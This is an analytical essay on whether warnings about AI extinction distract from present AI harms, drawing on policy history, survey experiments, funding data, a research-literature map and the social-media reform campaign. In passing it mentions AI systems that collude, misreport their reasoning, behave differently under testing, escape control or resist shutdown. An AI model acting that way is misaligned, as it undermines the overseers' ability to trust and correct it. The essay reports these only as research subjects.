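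They added that rules written for a future superintelligence might be the wrong rules for today. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly would make sense to someone who feared a machine escaping onto the internet, but they could also make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies. This objection would apply even if parliaments had unlimited time, since a law could still help one cause and hurt the other.

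The critics objected to ranking extinction by AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they didn't want research on existential risk to stop. They thought some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, would be useful right away. They also conceded that talk of superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, though they feared it might backfire. This concession is consistent with Häggström's more hopeful case, in which total attention grows and both causes gain.

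### An executive order and a summit

Governments made their first large responses that autumn. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It also directed federal agencies to act on harms that reformers had been documenting for years, including bias, fraud, invasions of privacy and job losses.

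Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with a narrower agenda. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* said the summit would focus on misuse, such as biological or cyber-attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It said this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

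The first day's agenda reflected that choice. Delegates discussed risks in four groups. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme*, three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control, while the fourth covered AI's effects on society, including democracy, human rights and fairness. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the countries promised to cooperate on AI that was safe, "human-centric" and protective of human rights.

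The summit's more lasting results came from the narrower agenda. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and study their safety. They also said Bengio would lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. The summit didn't create a comparable institute to address biased decisions or the exploitation of workers.

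### The argument, premise by premise

In its simplest form, the distraction argument holds that extinction talk shifts political attention, which is limited, and so present harms go unaddressed. Swoboda and colleagues give a more detailed version with two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who favor self-regulation, corporate messages about future risks, and laws aimed at future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of the seven authors works for the institute that published the pause letter, but the paper's reasoning is open enough for readers to check.

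There is little support for the claim that the warnings fueled hype about AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is the success of ChatGPT, which would have increased both investment and fear. That is a good reason to doubt that the warnings caused the boom, although they could still have added to it. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

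They reply that executives of large companies influence policy in every industry, and that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics or campaigners with no corporate interest. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but blame the executives' existing power rather than the warnings. That seems mostly right, though a warning about extinction can still give executives a reason to take part in policy discussions.

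They are less convincing about corporate messages. Their main example is Google, whose chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company will usually apologize for a public scandal, so the apology is weak evidence of which risks it discusses with lawmakers in private, where the distraction would matter more.

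The events of 2023 test the claim about politicians better than they test the other claims. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that leaders concentrated on future AI, and cite the Biden order's provisions on present harms. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized models. The veto shows that one governor could resist the focus on catastrophe, but legislators had already spent time on the bill.

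Extinction talk probably did shift the political focus of at least one important meeting, the Bletchley summit. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasized existential risk, but argue that international meetings should deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. This explains some of the emphasis, but bias can also be an international problem, because companies sell the same chatbots and hiring software in dozens of countries.

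Biden's order on AI is better evidence against the next step in the argument, that limited focus leads to neglect. He signed it seven months after the pause letter and five months after the extinction statement. If those warnings had quickly driven everyday harms out of politics, the order would likely have omitted those harms, but it covered them in detail. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that the total attention available is always fixed.

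The executive order is a weak test of whether one agenda crowds out the other, however, because adding a chapter to an order takes almost no effort, while a legislature has to choose which bills to debate and an agency has to choose what its engineers work on. Nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings. The White House had already published a blueprint on bias and privacy in 2022, so some of the provisions on those subjects were probably coming anyway. The order shows that a government can take up both agendas at once, but it can't show whether either one lost anything as a result.

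Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend a month removing toxic material from its training data, and someone worried about losing control of AI might think that month wasted. A critic could defend the claim that such trade-offs exist, but it is much smaller than the one *Nature*'s editors made. Researchers have since also run experiments to test whether extinction talk reduces concern about present harms.

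### Whose interests the warnings serve

A critic can reject the argument about attention and still think the warnings are self-serving. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and founded a competing AI company the same year, and Reuters reported that his foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter. Mitchell said the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Lazar and colleagues warned against trusting people who want both to sell fire and to run the fire brigade. They thought the rules industry leaders had proposed against rogue AI would strengthen those leaders' own position.

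But companies had interests on both sides. According to the Center for AI Safety, no leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument, saying that speculation about the future shouldn't crowd out attention to current problems. Meta gives its AI models away, and the limits on open release that some safety campaigners want would hurt its business. A Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, co-wrote the July essay on finite attention. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning about extinction, it would also discredit some of the replies.

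Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that scaring people is a good way to avoid regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a firm that says its own product might kill everyone invites lawmakers to act now. That makes a coordinated trick unlikely, but executives could both sincerely believe in the danger and prefer rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

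Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. In this case, motives matter more when judging the proposed remedy than when judging the danger. A legislator can ignore an executive's opinion of the probability of extinction and ask independent scientists. But if the executive proposes a licensing system for AI, the legislator should find out whether it would shut out smaller rivals, even if the danger were certain. Critics accused the companies of self-interest again in autumn 2026, when the companies could point to more evidence of danger and had much more money at stake.

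### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Later summits didn't keep Bletchley's focus on extreme risk. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts kept safety on the agenda but added innovation and inclusion. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and its program covered work, culture and AI in the public interest. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates in Paris he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and British officials complained that it didn't deal adequately with national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with "people, planet and progress" as guiding themes and safe and trusted AI as one of seven topics.

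If extinction talk had been holding back everyday reform, reformers should have gained as it became less prominent. The summit agendas did give more time to work, the environment and access to technology. But these summits can't make law, and much of the excitement in Paris was about investment. More time on the program for inclusion does little for someone a biased hiring system has rejected, unless a government follows it with a rule.

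The British institute is a better test because it has staff and a budget. A few days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

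The institute's name no longer included "safety," but it kept much of its work on catastrophic misuse. Among everyday harms, fraud and child abuse became higher priorities and bias became a lower one. Both existential and everyday harms got more priority if ministers could describe them as crime or national security, which was hardest to do for bias. The result therefore doesn't fit a simple contest between existential risk and everyday reform.

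Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending both its reporting rule for powerful models and its instructions on bias and civil rights. In that case, less federal concern about extreme risk didn't leave more room for work on everyday harms. But the repeal isn't evidence that the extinction warnings had been protecting the work on bias, since Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the whole order. In early 2025, the belief that any regulation would slow AI down hurt both causes more than they hurt each other.

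## What has been measured: public concern, money and research

In its simplest form, the distraction argument is that people who hear more about extinction will care less about the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to select a flattering result afterwards. Their findings are mostly reassuring for people who warn about extinction, but they concern worry, and a person can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another. Money and researchers' time are more limited, and there is less evidence about how those are divided.

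### Headlines and worry

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read five about the harm AI does to society now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would be less likely to affect the answers.

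In the first experiment, in February 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked another 3,000 people, half of them British, how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, what impact it would have if it happened. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 more Americans.

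Participants in the June experiment were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. They thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since extinction would be worse than biased hiring. The ten-point scale may partly explain it, because someone who rates the impact of mass unemployment at 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

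The table below shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of those tests would still be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted p-values are stricter.

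| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
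| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. In February they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies. But only one of the six positive estimates for immediate harm is statistically significant after adjustment, so a blog post on the experiments, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in concluding that extinction warnings clearly raise concern about immediate harm.

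In the May experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049 would have been. These readers also rated the likelihood of immediate harms 0.36 higher, though with much weaker statistical support, so their overall worry may hardly have changed.

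The June experiment didn't reproduce the fall. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in May therefore looks unlikely among Americans, but a small one is still possible. Half of the May sample was British, so a difference between the two countries could also explain why the results differ.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments involved no trade-offs. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, and the extinction group read five extra headlines without missing any others. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction may displace one about a biased welfare system, leaving readers unaware of a problem that would have worried them. A more realistic test would give all participants the same number of stories but, for some of them, replace some of the stories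 about bias with stories about extinction.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect than a single exposure, or people could stop noticing them. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, well before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made the danger feel less hypothetical. Hoes described the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems.

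### What the critics made of it

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the replies to the 2023 extinction statement, responded to the experiments by saying that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". In comments quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and he didn't think the second kind had happened either. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

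Other researchers think the second question is still open. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals. They point out that extinction talk could still affect which subjects reach the political agenda, where funding and expertise go, and what regulators attend to. Narayanan's examples of mutual benefit are relevant to these effects, but he selected them and they are not a count of gains and losses.

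The argument has also shifted from attention to the quality of policy analysis. Five months after the experiments appeared, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, still urged people to concentrate on accountability instead of "AGI and longtermist abstractions". Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, they said the group also took long-term risks seriously. Part of their complaint was that extreme optimism and pessimism weaken the analysis behind AI policy. A survey of public concern can't settle whether this is true, because people could worry equally about both kinds of harm while legislators rely on a poor description of the technology.

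### Does everyday reform distract from extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could also test whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risks, since the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Their article reports only the effect of the extinction headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could run the comparison.

A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* noticed the gap and argued that concern about existential risk and concern about everyday harms may affect each other differently. The commenter reasoned that halting the development of advanced AI would also delay many everyday harms, or at least leave more time to deal with them. But someone who thinks that bias is the real problem may look for a clever fix for it and draw money and talent away from alignment research. The first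 point is weaker for products already in use, because a ban on superintelligence wouldn't help a teenager who already can't stop scrolling.

The post also makes the related claim that AI ethics has "poisoned the well" for concern about extinction. It says American officials came to associate the word "safety" with the ethics camp's causes and stopped listening, although they were willing to discuss existential risk once someone explained it. This is plausible, since British ministers also dropped the word from the name of their institute. If so, AI ethics damaged the reputation of work on existential risk, which is different from taking attention away from it. No one has measured how many officials reacted this way, and the post offers no evidence beyond the author's impression.

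A very small study tested for distraction in both directions. Friedrich, in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, surveyed 82 people, mostly or entirely students, for a four-week project in an AI governance course that began in October 2023. Some answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias, and others answered in the opposite order. The first set of questions was meant to bring one danger to mind, so any distraction from the other should show up in the answers to the second set. Friedrich measured how serious people thought each problem was, whether they supported policies to deal with it, and whether they wanted to fund research on it.

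Neither order reduced concern about the second subject on any of the three measures. People who thought about AI safety first were more supportive of policy on AI bias, with a standardized effect of 0.23. The reverse order had no significant effect. People who worried more about one subject also tended, fairly weakly, to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28).

The increase in support could easily be luck. Friedrich made six comparisons, three in each direction, and even if question order had no effect, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent tests would pass the usual significance threshold. The evidence that there was no distraction is also weak. With about 41 people in each half, a study would miss an effect of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time, and a few survey questions are unlikely to shift opinions by that much. Still, this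 is the only one of these experiments that reports a result on whether everyday reform distracts from extinction, and the result does not support that claim.

### Where attention went

Worry has less political influence than salience, which is how high people rank an issue against others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, cites research showing that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions, rather than public opinion, decide policy. It argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement and that campaigners should talk about concrete harms instead. If that is right, campaigners focused on extinction have their own reason to want everyday harms in the news.

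Measuring salience requires making people choose among risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts picked, from a list of 24 AI risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk on average. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities each received 21.6%.

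Although each expert had only three votes, concerns from both agendas ranked near the top, and fewer than a third of the experts voted for any one risk. But the question limited them to five years, which leaves out some of what people who fear extinction expect. The rankings also depended on how the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields.

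News coverage gives a rough idea of what the public was hearing. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the risks in a large collection of news stories. Existential risk made up only about 3.5% of the total, so it evidently didn't dominate the news. Risks arising from AI governance, such as the side effects of regulation, made up 6.1%. But a count of stories can't show whether coverage of existential risk displaced stories about bias, or whether one dramatic front page influences politicians more than a hundred short reports.

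Google searches are closer than survey answers to what people do unprompted. An analysis from late 2023 examined whether interest in existential risk drew searches away from 14 topics related to present harms. Four were issues, such as algorithmic bias and copyright. The other ten were advocates, such as Timnit Gebru, and organizations, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

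Comparing the trends directly would be misleading, because ChatGPT's success increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. The analyst therefore assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and each topic, removed that influence statistically, and treated any remaining connection as the effect of existential risk on the topic. This works only if nothing else affects both. If senators at a televised hearing asked about extinction and deepfakes, for example, searches for both would increase, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that interest in extinction had increased interest in deepfakes. The analyst admitted that such influences probably existed and called the evidence weak.

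For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender seemed to rise by about 0.4 of a standard deviation and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by about 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to −0.10). The analysis treats copyright as the only possible exception, but its estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02).

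Those negative estimates are compatible with rising interest. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction became news in spring 2023, more than searches for any other topic on the list, so any displacement would have slowed an increase. The copyright estimate is particularly hard to interpret because many people look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, all critics of AI companies, gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the time of the extinction warnings. This fits Häggström's hopeful case, in which total attention grows. But journalists often wanted these critics to explain why extinction was the wrong thing to worry about. Interviews on that subject give critics an audience but may not draw attention to the people harmed by biased algorithms.

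### Where the money went

A foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes, so displacement should be easiest to find in budgets. Two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, funded critics of biased and exploitative AI before 2023 and continued to do so afterwards. The table compares grants from the same foundation to the same group, with each total divided by the number of years it covered. AI for the People is an American non-profit that works on race and technology, and DAIR is Gebru's institute.

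| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three groups got more per year from the same foundation, and MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 over two years in 2023. At least two of these grants, both from Ford, came in August, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so staff may have made some of the decisions before the warnings could influence them. MacArthur had also given DAIR $1 million for two years in 2021, but had listed no renewal by autumn 2023. These are only three well-known organizations, and a small charity with less publicity could have had a much harder year.

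On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised a larger sum, more than $200 million, for work on the present effects of AI. They did not say over how many years they would give it. In October 2025, Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network and seven other funders announced Humanity AI, a joint fund of $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, work, culture and security, so only part of the money will go to what people in this debate usually mean by everyday reform.

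The most important donor on the existential-risk side is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave more than $300 million to AI safety in the roughly eight years to the end of 2023. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research proposals.

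Humanity AI's promise works out at $100 million a year, well above Coefficient Giving's average up to 2023. This doesn't mean that everyday reform is better funded, because it compares a promise with past spending, and Coefficient Giving's grants have grown. A grant for testing whether chatbots deceive their users could also count toward either cause, and neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own researchers. The figures do show that large donors were still making new commitments to address present harms more than two years after the extinction warnings.

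### Whose money it would have been

Growth on both sides doesn't rule out displacement, because everyday reform might have grown faster without competition from existential risk. Testing this would require knowing what each donor would otherwise have done with the money.

If Coefficient Giving had not funded AI safety, it would probably have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. It chooses causes by how important, neglected and solvable they seem, and its other large programs include global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. If its staff decided that AI posed no threat to human survival, they would probably move much of the money to one of those programs rather than to campaigns against biased hiring software. In that case AI safety has taken money from causes like malaria prevention, which is a real loss, but not the loss to everyday technology reform that the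 distraction argument describes.

The same reasoning applies to Ford, which describes its mission as reducing inequality. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League fit that mission because biased software tends to harm people who are already disadvantaged. If Ford had not made those grants, it would more plausibly have funded another civil rights group than a laboratory studying deceptive AI. Its support for everyday reform therefore probably took little money from AI safety, and the claim that either cause diverts money from the other is weak for these donors.

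The case for displacement is stronger where one budget covers the whole subject, as it might at a national research agency with a program on "trustworthy AI", or at a new foundation that has decided to work on AI but not on which problems. Critics would have a much better case if they studied funders like these instead of comparing the totals of donors who already had different aims.

Funding for one field can also draw staff away from the other. A safety institute with a generous donor can outbid a small auditing charity for an engineer, even if the donor would never have supported the charity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open what effects funding has, including whether some sources encourage researchers to attack the other side instead of working with it.

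### What the researchers work on

If the two camps studied the same problems, a grant to one would often serve both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped in detail what each field works on, using 3,550 research papers up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an earlier collection of 383 papers with 1,397 from companies, university groups, non-profits and individual researchers.

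The two researchers used software to find words that tend to appear together, then drew up lists of the risks and remedies in each field. One of them read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories. The researcher did this once with the list for the paper's own field and once with both lists combined. An ethics paper placed in a safety category was a sign of overlap.

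The fields differ roughly as their reputations suggest. Ethics papers deal most often with discrimination, and some cover subjects that safety researchers almost never touch, such as software that manages workers or the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Safety papers discuss AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in its design, a practice almost completely absent from the safety papers.

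But much of the safety research has little to do with extinction. The risks it covers most often involve poor specification, including models that fit their training data too closely and tests that don't measure what they're meant to. The most common kind of remedy is robustness, meaning reliable performance when conditions change or someone tries to trick the system. A hospital using AI to read scans would benefit from that work whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Counting every safety paper as work on existential risk would therefore greatly exaggerate how much research effort goes into preventing extinction.

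Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe concerns that AI ethics and AI safety share, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data and malicious use, but the two fields often have different reasons for them. Ethics researchers usually want a model to be explainable so that people can hold someone accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want to understand it well enough to prevent the failure. Both worry about models that anyone can download, but safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse them, while ethics researchers focus more on who is responsible for them. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could therefore use the same technique and still recommend different laws.

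The vocabularies have also become more alike over time, with safety papers moving toward ethics papers more than the reverse. This could mean that safety researchers have taken up more of the problems of deployed systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the recent change comes instead from researchers in both fields writing with the same AI tools, which makes their prose more similar.

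Only one person assigned the map's categories, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. An abstract may mention governance in its last sentence because reviewers like to see it. A paper on biased medical software in a medical journal wouldn't be in the collection. The map also doesn't show what individual researchers gave up when they chose a subject.

The overlap is most useful to funders for choosing projects that could serve both camps, such as better benchmarks or better ways to explain a model's outputs. But a grant for those won't pay for interviews with warehouse workers whose shifts an algorithm sets, or for research on whether a future AI would resist being switched off. Those projects still compete for money if they share a budget.

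## A decade of social media reform and one group's move to AI

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, spent its first years campaigning against addictive design and then turned to AI. Because it had to divide its staff and money between the two subjects, its history is a more direct test of crowding out than the budgets of foundations that never shared an aim.

### From a presentation to a movement

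In the early 2010s Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, worried about products that compete for people's attention. His presentation asking colleagues to minimize distraction went viral and launched a campaign called Time Well Spent, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective*. In 2018 he founded the center with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando.

They argued that companies selling advertising earn more when people stay longer, so their designers add red notification badges, endless feeds, and rewards that arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. Asking users to show more willpower would do little while companies paid skilled people to wear it down.

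Parts of the industry took up the message quickly. In 2018 Apple and Google added tools to their phones for tracking and limiting screen time, and Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". Neither step changed how the companies made money. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary with Harris as its main subject, reached more than 100 million people, according to The Great Simplification, a podcast that interviewed him in March 2026.

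### The calls in January 2023

Harris said in that interview that he and Raskin got calls in January 2023 from people inside AI laboratories. The callers said a large jump in capability was coming, competition between the laboratories was out of control, and somebody had to alert Washington and the public. Harris, who hadn't been following AI closely, asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years weren't already handling the problem.

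Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they learned into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", for audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris calls what followed a "full pivot" to AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, so the callers were right that a more capable model was close. Because he hasn't named them, outsiders can't judge how well they understood the danger, or whether they had other reasons to want a rival slowed down.

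One of his reasons for the move is the race among AI companies. He compares them to banks before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that refused to sell risky products lost business to banks that sold them, and the public paid for the collapse. Another reason is that AI's benefits can't cancel its dangers. Even if one AI cured cancer, another could escape human control and destroy whatever the cure had gained. He regards social media as an early and simple case of the same problem, so he denies that he changed the subject.

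### Was social media a misaligned AI?

Harris calls the software that ranks posts a "baby AI". It only chose what a billion people saw and in what order, but he says this was enough to wreck democracies and create the most anxious and depressed generation of his lifetime. In his terms, the software was misaligned with young people's mental health and with honest public debate.

The comparison with social media fits one part of the alignment problem well. Safety researchers worry about systems that pursue a measurable substitute for what people want. A feed that treats minutes watched as a sign of satisfaction makes this mistake, because it counts a teenager who can't stop scrolling at two in the morning as satisfied. Competition discourages any single company from correcting the mistake.

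The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the developers intended. The companies wanted people to spend time in their apps, so for them the feeds may have worked rather well. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that a California jury found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. If that is right, the failure lay mostly with the companies. A law that made them pay for the damage might have prevented it, but alignment research wouldn't have, because the software was doing much of what its owners wanted.

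The history of social media offers almost no evidence about loss of control over AI, because it doesn't show whether people could correct a system that resisted correction. A ranking algorithm doesn't resist being switched off, and Meta could disable autoplay for every teenager tomorrow. Harris himself points to newer AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

The damage is also hard to measure. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Their opinions on policy became less polarized, but they knew less about the news. A month-long experiment on adults can't detect harm that builds up over a childhood, or harm to people who quit while everybody around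 them stays online, so it doesn't refute Harris. But it gives little support to the claim that feeds wrecked democracies.

### Limits, codes and standards

The best evidence on screen-time limits also comes from economists. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. People who were allowed to set their own daily limits on apps used Facebook, Instagram and similar services about 22 minutes less a day, a fall of 16%. People who were paid to cut down for three weeks used the apps 56 minutes less a day during that period, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

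The lasting effect suggests that use is partly habit, and the demand for limits suggests that many people want help with self-control. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. But the participants were adult volunteers, and most of their use continued. The results are weaker evidence about limits that a court or a company imposes on a 15-year-old, who may open a different app.

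Reforms that change default settings don't depend on users' willpower. Under Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, online services that children are likely to use must set privacy protections high by default and avoid designs that nudge children into weakening them. Parliament ordered the code in a 2018 law, and companies had to comply from September 2021. In the months before that deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening.

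Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner in Britain, later counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and 2024. The largest number came in 2021. The timing suggests the code had an effect, but European legislation and political pressure in the United States were building at the same time. A count of announcements also gives a private account and a new help page the same weight, and it doesn't show whether children slept better.

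Voluntary standards have had a less visible role. IEEE 7000, which an international engineers' association published in 2021, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during a system's design. Engineers identify the people a product will affect, ask what those people value, and turn the answers into testable requirements. IEEE 7000 doesn't forbid autoplay or any other feature, and a company that profits from autoplay can ignore the standard. It is most useful to a team that already wants to do better and needs a method, or to a legislator or court looking for a benchmark of careful design.

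### The trials of 2026

In the United States, the largest changes came through the courts. In March 2026, the California jury awarded $3 million in compensation to Kaley, a 20-year-old who said the platforms had addicted her as a child. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Punitive damages doubled the award to $6 million. Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

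New Mexico won a larger sum. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that the company had created a public nuisance, a claim that states have traditionally used against conduct such as polluting a waterway. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the judge's five-year order also limits teenagers' use, restricts notifications, and requires Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with children. The chatbot requirement shows that a legal theory reformers developed for social media was already being applied to AI.

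The order against Meta applies only in New Mexico, allows teenagers 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and sets no deadline for the new features, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). The judge said he couldn't order changes to the recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. He cited free-speech protection and Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, as KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. Without a trial, YouTube had changed its autoplay default for teenagers five years earlier.

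Later in August, Meta agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years. Under the deal, teenagers on Instagram and Facebook will have a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and will no longer see "like" counts, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) adds that Meta will block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and let outside auditors measure how well it detects users' ages. But autoplay will stay on unless teenagers switch it off. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, praised the audits but compared the time limit to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day. He also objected that the deal lets Meta define harm and does not require it to change its recommendations.

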